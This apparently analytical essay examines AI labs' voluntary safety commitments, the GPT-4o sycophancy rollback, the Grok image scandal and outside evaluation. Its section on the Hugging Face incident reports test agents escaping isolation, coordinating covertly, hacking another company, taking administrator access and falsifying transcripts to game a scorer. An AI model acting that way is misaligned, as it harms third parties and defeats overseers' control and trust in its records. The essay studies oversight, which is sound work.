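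Whether either company technically broke its promise depends on the wording. The White House commitment sets no deadline, so Google can argue that a late report still counts. OpenAI and the other companies that signed in July 2023 limited the commitments to models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", and they gave GPT-4 as an example of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, GPT-4.1 was clearly covered and OpenAI broke its promise. If the frontier moves as new models appear, GPT-4.1 probably falls outside, because stronger models were already on sale when it came out. In the earlier formula for a lab's decision, such loose wording lowers q, the chance that outsiders agree a lab has done something wrong and respond.

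Criticism did lead to some disclosure. Google published a short model card in April, which several experts called sparse, and OpenAI opened a web page in May with safety results for its models. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. But neither company withdrew its model or paid a fine. The disclosures also came too late to influence the releases. If Gemini had been dangerous, people would have been using it for weeks before anyone outside Google could have known. California law now requires frontier developers to publish a report by the time they release a new model.

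### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic was the first lab to publish a safety framework, which included a much more demanding promise than anything in the White House commitments. The original Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) defined a series of AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous microbes. As models became capable of more harm, the company would need stricter security and stronger safeguards against misuse. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". It expected the requirements for the next level to be "difficult, binding constraints", although only Anthropic could enforce them. In a footnote, it added that other companies' dangerous models would not justify dangerous models of its own.

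Anthropic also used the promise to win over officials. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its statement for the British government, described the commitment to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

The company did follow through on the third level of safeguards, which it activated in May 2025. These are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) later wrote that the policy had pushed it to build better classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous content, and that it had done so at reasonable cost. Most of the breaches it has admitted were small. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others.

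Anthropic had also been loosening its rules. The October 2024 revision doubled the interval between comprehensive tests from three months to six. It also no longer required the stricter safeguards when a model showed early signs that it could copy itself and survive on its own, only further evaluation and faster preparation. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it activated the third-level safeguards, it decided that its security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

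Anthropic published these changes and its reasons for them. On insiders, for example, it argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, which doesn't require theft. That argument is sensible, but a company that writes its own rules can usually find a sensible argument for relaxing one it would struggle to meet. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the company changed the rule because of the argument or because the rule was hard to meet.

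The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its safety policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards strong enough to "keep risks below acceptable levels". The rewrite removed that language and turned many of the tougher requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

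Anthropic still promises some things whatever its rivals do, such as keeping its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. It also promises to delay development in two situations. If it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. It will also wait if all its competitors at that level can make such an argument and Anthropic can't yet match them. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, when a promise to pause would be hardest to keep. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it hasn't promised to.

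In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals it sets for itself and, every three to six months, a Risk Report on the dangers of its models. It says the goals are not hard commitments, but by its own assessment it has met at least one early. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 it finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months ahead of schedule.

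### Why Anthropic said it changed course

Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite is that the risk to society depends on every developer. It argues that if it paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME*, according to Futurism, that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Both executives thus came close to admitting that pressure on individual companies can't replace a rule for all of them.

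Anthropic also found its thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory trials were inconclusive, and by the time they finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and rivals to act, but the results were too uncertain to make a strong case.

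Anthropic acknowledges that the race it fears, in which a pause would hand the lead to careless developers, "has not yet arisen". It therefore gave up its promise to pause in anticipation of a conflict between safety and competition. That was more honest than waiting until the last moment, but it means the promise was never tested.

Anthropic was also approaching another threshold at the time. Under its old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to make a case that it had reduced the risks of misaligned AI to acceptable levels. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this threshold, but admitted that confidently ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, the new policy replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the obligation. Anthropic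 did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which addressed some of the same issues.

Outsiders disagreed about how much the rewrite mattered. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund disliked it at first but then warmed to it. They had never thought Anthropic very likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow. They also point out that the old promise had an escape clause. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor heading for imminent global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could loosen them if a competitor was merely about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

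Few people seem to have noticed how loosely Anthropic's safety policy bound it. Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite at Anthropic, concedes in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". Williams and Freund think Anthropic failed to correct that impression. If so, the company was credited with a firm promise while keeping much of the freedom a looser one allows.

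### OpenAI's clause on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. It wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the overall risk anyway, so a similar model of its own might add little.

OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are stricter than the headlines about the clause might suggest, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The last one is also fairly easy to meet, since a lab can be more careful than a reckless competitor without being very careful. The clause drew criticism in the press but no legal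 penalty.

Google had already cited competition when it abandoned an older promise. In 2018, after employees protested against a military contract called Project Maven, it said it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Wildeford recounts that Google removed that commitment early in 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. By then it had fired employees who protested against Project Nimbus, its $1.2 billion contract with Israel. Staff pressure had led Google to make the promise but did not stop the company from dropping it.

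Each of these companies may be right that it would achieve little by holding back alone. But when several labs make their safeguards depend on what their rivals do, one reckless company can weaken the safeguards at all of them.

### What happened when Anthropic reached a threshold

Anthropic's policy change had practical consequences within nine months. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 the company declared it had met its threshold for automated research, which concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress. The declaration appeared in an amended prospectus, the document a company files with regulators before selling shares to the public. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

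In August, Anthropic had reported that AI progress was accelerating by less than a factor of two. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published by the outside non-profit evaluator METR five days before the declaration, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then. Zinner notes that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold.

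In this review, the new arrangement worked fairly well as a source of information. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data, and METR published a disagreement with the company that outsiders could not have reached on their own. It's less clear that the review prompted the declaration, because Anthropic had written on 2 November, before METR published, that it might "imminently meet" the threshold.

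Under the 2025 policy, a model able to cause such a dramatic acceleration would have required much stronger safeguards, and Anthropic would have had to pause if it couldn't provide them, unless it used the escape clause. The comparison isn't exact, because the old rule applied to a particular model, while Anthropic based its November decision on forecasts about future ones. It did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold. Under the current policy, the company must, among other things, log all critical AI development work, use AI to search the logs for threats, and pursue ambitious security research, but it does not have to pause. At the end of November, Amodei announced a voluntary delay to the next training run.

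This makes one of Anthropic's arguments for the new policy more convincing. Williams and Freund explain that the old rules gave the company an incentive not to admit that it had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could mean expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic did admit it once doing so no longer had those consequences. But the same fact counts against relying on self-imposed limits. If a company decides for itself whether it must stop, a more demanding rule gives it a stronger reason to decide that it doesn't have to yet. An outside authority would not have that problem, though it would need access to the same data.

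### The price of changing a promise

Anthropic's rewrite damaged its standing with people who follow AI safety closely. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many of them thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some concluded that no lab's safety promises were worth anything. That could make it harder for Anthropic to hire and keep staff, but nobody has measured the effect.

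Investors did not visibly punish Anthropic for criticism of its safety record. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, which announced a statement accusing Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI that it warns about. More than 1,000 people eventually signed the statement, including Nobel laureates. *AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that Anthropic held its initial public offering the next day and raised more than $81 billion, the most any company has raised in one, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The price might have been higher without the controversy, but a company that can raise this much a day after prominent critics attack its safety record has little financial reason to fear another such statement.

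Critics had little legal recourse. American consumer-protection law prohibits companies from deceiving the public, so a lab that secretly broke a precise promise might face legal action. But Anthropic and OpenAI rewrote their policies openly, which makes deception much harder to argue.

### From promise to industry practice to law

Wildeford is more hopeful, and describes voluntary commitments as an early stage of regulation. One company tries a safety practice, others copy it, and experts come to regard it as normal. Courts can then use it to decide whether a company has been negligent, and legislators can write it into law once they know it works. American aviation developed roughly this way. Airlines adopted safety standards through their industry associations, and the government later built on them.

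AI companies have copied one another's safety policies. Anthropic writes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies with one by early 2026. This was partly due to the Seoul commitments, under which companies had agreed to produce a framework. But companies can copy a weaker policy just as easily, and Williams and Freund worry that others will follow Anthropic in dropping promises to pause without adopting its Risk Reports.

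The second stage depends on negligence law, under which an injured person can win damages by showing that a company failed to take reasonable care. Wildeford draws on work by the legal scholars Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who argue that existing law covers careless AI development. Judges often consider what similar companies do, so a lab that skips a test its competitors all run would have a weaker defense. American officials expected courts to treat the recombinant DNA guidelines similarly.

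But common practice doesn't settle whether a lab was careless. In a 1932 American case, an appeals court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their boats had no working radios, even though most tug companies did not supply them. A court could similarly find that all the AI labs had been careless. That helps victims, but it also means a lab can't be sure that keeping its promises will protect it from liability. A lab may even prefer vague promises, since an injured person's lawyers could quote a precise one against it. Liability will remain a mostly theoretical deterrent until judges say what reasonable care requires of a lab. They may get a chance to do so in the new lawsuits over loss of control of AI systems that Hiscott and Hendrycks report.

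Negligence cases also come only after someone has been harmed, as do many safety laws. Wildeford gives the example of the Austin Dam in Pennsylvania, which collapsed in 1911, killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. He doubts that society can safely learn about advanced AI this way, because the first serious failure might be too large to recover from. He also thinks the technology may be moving too fast for a process that took decades in aviation. He concludes that voluntary commitments are a good start but will soon need stronger measures to support them.

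Some promises have become law. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and both Anthropic and Williams and Freund trace those rules partly to the companies' voluntary policies. This is good evidence that promises can lead to binding rules. But lawmakers mainly adopted the duty to have and publish a framework, which most leading labs were already doing. Anthropic's original promise to stop if its safeguards fell behind would have been the most burdensome for a lab, and Anthropic dropped it while, by its own account, safety had yet to gain meaningful traction with the federal government.

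## Two released products changed after complaints: GPT-4o and Grok

Outsiders can rarely check whether a lab is following its safety framework, but anyone with an account can test a released product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its GPT-4o model within days, without any legal threat, after users complained that it flattered them. In January 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI, which faced many legal threats, restricted its chatbot, Grok, after people used it to make sexualised images of women and children.

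### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. It made no announcement, because it expected the change to be subtle. Users soon complained that the model agreed with them far too readily, a fault called sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them.

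By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the fault arose. The company trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to produce more answers that score well. The April update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new score, combined with other changes that had each looked beneficial, weakened the main score, which had limited flattery.

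OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. The automated test results generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, and OpenAI had to weigh their concerns against the favourable results. It released the update, and later said that doing so was "the wrong call".

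Users had therefore helped to cause the fault that their complaints exposed, because they rewarded flattery when rating single answers. This complicates the idea that customers keep a lab careful, since users became a useful check only when enough of them objected in public.

Criticism may also have improved OpenAI's explanation. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said mainly that the company had relied too much on short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, called the statement "relatively thin" and mentioned that several journalists had already contacted him. OpenAI published a fuller account on 2 May, which Willison praised.

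In that account, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases, let volunteers try some new versions early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the only evidence was its testers' judgement. That last commitment would have changed the decision to release in April. But these commitments are voluntary, and OpenAI still decides when a tester's doubts are serious enough to block a release.

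Restoring the old version also left an older problem in place. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* cites *Rolling Stone* reports of ChatGPT reinforcing people's delusions, a pattern that began before the April update. Users reacted strongly to the sudden change for the worse, but had paid less attention to this problem because it built up gradually and mostly in private conversations.

### Grok's images of real people

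People can use Grok privately through its app, its website or X, the social network that Musk also controls. When they tag the @Grok account in a discussion on X, it replies publicly, with an image if they ask for one. In spring 2025 xAI let the account edit pictures, and by May users were asking it to undress women. On 23 and 24 December, the company added a button for editing images that other people had posted on X.

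Within days, users were making sexualised images of real people in huge numbers. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million such images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada cites these figures in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the report of a five-month investigation under Canadian privacy law. The commissioner took no position on the exact number.

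X and xAI told the commissioner that they began investigating on 28 December. xAI said nothing publicly for days. News of an apology from Grok spread, but Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out that a user had asked the chatbot to write it. On 2 January Musk replied to a Grok image of a toaster in a bikini, saying he couldn't stop laughing.

The restrictions came in steps, as officials in more countries became involved.

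| Date | Complaints and official action | What X and xAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 28 December to 7 January | Victims and the press complain. French ministers alert prosecutors, and the British regulator Ofcom contacts X. | Search for offending images and act against some users |
| 8 January | Complaints continue. | Stop @Grok from answering requests for such images, and limit its image tool to paying subscribers |
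| 9 to 12 January | Britain's prime minister raises the possibility of banning X. Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok. Ofcom opens an investigation. | No major new restriction |
| 14 January | California's attorney general announces an investigation. | Extend the safeguards to the private versions of Grok, including for paying users |
| 15 to 26 January | Canada and the European Commission open investigations. The Philippines blocks Grok for five days. | Promise the Philippines to remove certain tools |

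Public anger was mostly responsible for the restrictions of 8 January, because no country had yet blocked Grok and Ofcom, the British regulator, had not opened its formal case. X did know, though, that French prosecutors and Ofcom, which had the power to fine it, were paying attention. The wider restrictions came four days after the first national block and two days after Ofcom announced its case, so legal threats probably mattered more by then. But the outcry was still going on, and the dates alone can't separate its effect from that of the legal threats.

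RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*, a law firm's commentary, reports that X used location-based blocking to stop people from generating these images in places where they are illegal. If X had been worried only about its reputation, it would have had little reason to base the restriction on national borders.

The blocks in Asia worked like a crude form of prior approval, since Grok could return to each country only when its government agreed. They put immediate pressure on X and xAI to make concessions. But all three governments had restored access by 1 February, and tests soon showed that the safeguards they had accepted were incomplete.

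### How well the restrictions worked

Public images of this kind did become less common. AI Forensics, another non-profit, analysed more than 20,000 images that Grok had made between 25 December and 1 January and found that over half showed people in minimal clothing. In a sample from 13 and 14 January, the share was close to 10 percent. Much of the drop therefore seems to have happened before the wider restrictions could have had much effect. However, the samples may differ in other ways, and the share doesn't measure how many images Grok was still making.

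Grok's private versions improved less than its public account. Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok after the new restrictions and published their results on 3 February in *Elon Musk's Grok still produces sexualised images at times*. They found that the public account no longer produced the same flood of images, but the chatbot still made sexualised pictures of people after the reporters warned it that the subjects did not consent or would feel humiliated.

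*Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports a think tank's finding that an overwhelming majority of the user-made content it examined in mid-January showed nudity or sexual activity. This is weaker evidence of failure, because explicit content doesn't always show a real person. *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (Clubic, 2026) reports that in June *Wired* found dozens of non-consensual sexual images of celebrities and an American politician still on Grok's website.

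X told the Canadian commissioner in March that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but it didn't give a baseline. xAI gave no figures for the separate app and website. The commissioner concluded in June that the companies had not shown that their safeguards worked.

The public account was the easiest part of Grok for outsiders to monitor, and it improved the most. It was also easier for a regulator to reach. Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI itself fell outside its investigation, according to a timeline by Digital Policy Alert, leaving Ofcom to pursue X. Public pressure and the law were both less able to reach the separate app, because images made there stay private unless a user shares them and British online safety law doesn't fully cover many chatbots.

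### What the regulators have done since

Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to block a service. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, shows that the case was still open after nine months, with no provisional finding. Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, which still cover intimate images and child abuse material.

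The investigation has already uncovered a fault largely unrelated to the reports about Grok that had prompted the case. Ofcom found that, in certain circumstances, account holders who hadn't proved their age could see pornography on X. X fixed this immediately after Ofcom raised it. An investigator with legal power to demand information can find faults that nobody has complained about, and a company may correct them long before it faces a fine.

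In the European Union, the Digital Services Act already required X to assess serious risks from its service. An investigation that the European Commission opened on 26 January covers whether X sent it a risk report on Grok's features before adding them (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). X would have had to report the risks but not wait for approval. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X's three annual risk reports never assessed Grok and that one of them classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

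The Commission had still not reached a decision by 3 December. Its first fine under the act, €120 million against X over misleading blue checkmarks, followed a two-year investigation. In September the US Justice Department backed X's attempt to have a court annul that fine (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). Regulators also face pressure, in this case from a foreign government that wanted weaker enforcement.

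Canada's commissioner had the least power. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) announced that X and xAI had broken the law but said he could not order them to comply. He asked Parliament for the power to impose financial penalties.

Lawsuits may prove more expensive than regulatory action. Three teenagers from Tennessee, the city of Baltimore and a British member of parliament, among others, have sued. Clubic reports that SpaceX, xAI's parent company since February, estimated its exposure to legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in a filing for its stock market listing.

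The speed of the GPT-4o withdrawal supports the case for public pressure, because no regulator could have investigated and ruled in four days. The Grok scandal also gave legislators a reason to act. In January the British government said it would bring into force a law against making non-consensual intimate images with AI, and an EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in December. Vergnolle doubts that new bans are the best answer when regulators have yet to enforce existing rules. Her objection is reasonable, but a specific ban may be easier to enforce than a general duty to manage risk.

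### Correcting a product and stopping research

Critics of GPT-4o and Grok had unusually strong evidence because users found the faults themselves and could prove them with screenshots. Few people needed an expert to explain why a chatbot shouldn't encourage an eating disorder or edit a photo to undress a child. In the formula for a lab's decision, the probability of discovery and the probability that outsiders would judge the product harmful were both close to 1.

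The remedies also cost the companies little. OpenAI still had the previous version of GPT-4o and could restore it in a day. xAI limited some image tools to subscribers, which may have brought in money. Canada's commissioner then recommended that X and xAI suspend Grok's image generator, Grok Imagine, on all their products until they could show that the safeguards worked. This would have been more expensive, and even after a worldwide scandal, the companies refused. They did agree to independent audits and regular reports.

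While a model is still in training, outsiders can't try it, so critics have to argue from a forecast, which a lab can dispute far more easily than 3 million pictures. Stopping the run would also set the lab back much more than restoring last week's version, because it would waste some of the computing the lab had paid for and might leave the lab behind its rivals.

The users of an internally deployed model are the lab's own staff. They may notice a fault and even prove it, but the evidence usually stays inside the company. The GPT-4o case shows that internal warnings can achieve little. Some of OpenAI's testers sensed a problem before the release, but the company overruled them. It changed its mind only after the update reached a product that 500 million people used each week. If OpenAI had kept the model for internal research, the testers' doubts might have been the only warning.

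The one condition that can sometimes hold inside a lab is that the company loses little by making the change. A developer can easily record what an internal model does, restrict its access to sensitive systems or go back to an earlier version. Staff might well win changes like these. Persuading the company to give up a model that speeds up its research would be much harder because it would lose far more, which is also why xAI kept its image generator running.

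Both corrections also came after the harm had begun. OpenAI says real-world use helps it find subtle faults, but it relies on testing before launch for severe risks such as biological weapons. X and xAI took more than ten days to introduce their main technical restrictions, and Canada's commissioner considered that too slow even for images.

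## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, and what outside investigators can see

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. An agent is an AI model that works through a long task by itself, running software and choosing its next steps. Nobody had told these agents to attack Hugging Face. Users had noticed the faults in GPT-4o and Grok, but most of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so the public had no chance to notice a fault before the break-in.

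### What the agents did

OpenAI was using a very hard test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a practice program in a prescribed way and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another, but it ran the test with weaker safeguards than its public products have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models.

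Many agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They got around their isolation and left messages for one another on an internal server. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were mainly looking for clues about how OpenAI's scoring program worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version didn't check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

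Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds and joined it anyway, although a few refused. Those that joined obtained some private data and credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging system. From 13 July, agents also broke further into OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had full administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI says that none of this affected its customers' data. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

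### How the attack became public

OpenAI had missed an early warning. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who dealt with a related server failure on 5 July did not know how much agents were communicating. They treated the failure as a security fault, and the repair happened to wipe the message board. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem, but by 8 July the agents had built a new board.

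According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face was the first to go public, announcing on 16 July that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It did not know at the time whose agent it was. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that it brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. A security alert led OpenAI to start its own investigation on 19 July, eight days after the agents had gained control of Hugging Face servers. OpenAI identified its connection to the attack the next day and publicly admitted its involvement on 21 July.

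OpenAI came forward quickly once it understood what had happened. But outsiders learned of the problem mainly because the agents had attacked another company, which had strong reasons to investigate and report it. Agents had been evading OpenAI's controls since May, but nobody outside the company seems to have known while they did so only on its own systems. If the agents had stayed on those systems, OpenAI would have decided whether the public found out.

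### What the incident cost OpenAI

OpenAI locked away the main model involved and paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. It also began requiring automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. After a severe alert, staff must normally stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI acknowledged "significant cost and delays to frontier research".

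This was a much bigger concession than restoring an old version of GPT-4o, but public pressure doesn't fully explain it. OpenAI had temporarily lost control of part of its own network, so it had good commercial reasons to stop and repair its defences even without public complaints. It also attributed some of the new safeguards to the abilities of its next model, Astra.

Pressure probably did more to get information out of the company. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that OpenAI faced significant pressure from security researchers and executives to explain itself. By then it had published a blog post and a seven-point update. A month later it released a full technical report, which included the embarrassing admissions that staff had seen a warning in May and that OpenAI's monitoring system had not been running on the test.

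Two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, citing the incident as an example. In September, Amodei also used the incident to argue for slowing down. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm.

### What METR and Redwood could investigate

The Decoder reported in July that METR, a non-profit evaluator, wanted AI companies to log incidents like this and investigate the worst in depth. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let outsiders study the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did so with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They took no payment and published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI.

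Wijk and colleagues greatly improved the public's understanding of the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts their count of about 700 agents with an earlier belief that only one or two took part. Early reports said the agents' motive was to steal the test answers, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents cared more about how to fool the scoring program. Hiding the answers to prevent a repeat would not remove that motive.

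The quality of the investigation depended heavily on OpenAI's cooperation. The company first offered two days on site, then invited the investigators back twice, for six days in all. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 agent transcripts that OpenAI had picked out for signs of the break-in. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The return visits led Wijk and colleagues to significantly expand and revise their report. OpenAI had not promised these visits, and the report would have been less reliable without them.

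OpenAI also allowed them to study only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and the final days of the attack on OpenAI's own network. The two sides agreed on seven questions, mainly about what the agents did and why. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how well it had investigated, or whether its planned repairs were adequate. A regulator would probably ask about those first. What the public knows about them comes mostly from OpenAI, which says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its understanding of the incident.

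OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It removed some details of how the main model had been trained and used, and the investigators were able to disclose that it had done so. They could not query that model themselves or search OpenAI's systems directly, but they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, whom they found forthcoming.

Even with complete access, the investigators would have struggled with the amount of material. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Wijk and colleagues relied on agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, using about $400,000 of computing credit from OpenAI. The same model had powered about 5 percent of the agents in the incident. The investigators checked what they could and found errors, but they could not rule out that Sol had misled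 them. They also found that about 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently in small experiments. After a more serious incident, inspectors may find that the AI systems under investigation have tampered with the evidence.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR had studied the danger of internal agents before the attack. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI and how fast it was improving.

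METR asked whether agents inside the labs could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not make it very hard to shut down. It expected that to change substantially within months. The July attack doesn't match this definition exactly, because OpenAI had launched the agents itself, but it showed that METR had been right to worry about what agents might do inside a lab before their release.

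The four companies could not veto the report, an improvement on some of METR's earlier arrangements, but they could limit it in other ways. METR first wrote a private report for each company, which then chose what non-public information METR could publish. Until it gave that approval, a company could also leave the project for any reason, and METR would not tell the public. A company could therefore withdraw with almost no penalty, because journalists and recruits can't punish a lab for leaving a study if they never hear that it took part.

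METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies influenced its work. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that had little relevance to the risk, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. These may have been sensible concessions for access, but customers and recruits would need comparisons like those the Toxics Release Inventory made possible in order to reward the safer lab.

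Confidentiality also limits who can act on a warning before publication. In February, METR (2026) described restricting its most sensitive information, such as the abilities of unreleased models, to the researchers directly involved, who refer to it by codename. These rules are reasonable, since a leak could help criminals or rival labs and would probably end METR's access. But because of them, very few people outside the labs could have discussed METR's findings in the two months between the end of the assessment period and the report.

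### Embedded evaluators

Until recently, outside groups mostly tested models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and nobody can check those by testing the model alone. Apollo, which had taken steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator, wants outside assessors to work inside a lab with the same access as an employee.

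In September, Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised "employee-like access" as well. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) links his promise to the alarm over the Hugging Face attack and to Anthropic's announcement. Both companies also signed a White House accord with a broader pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

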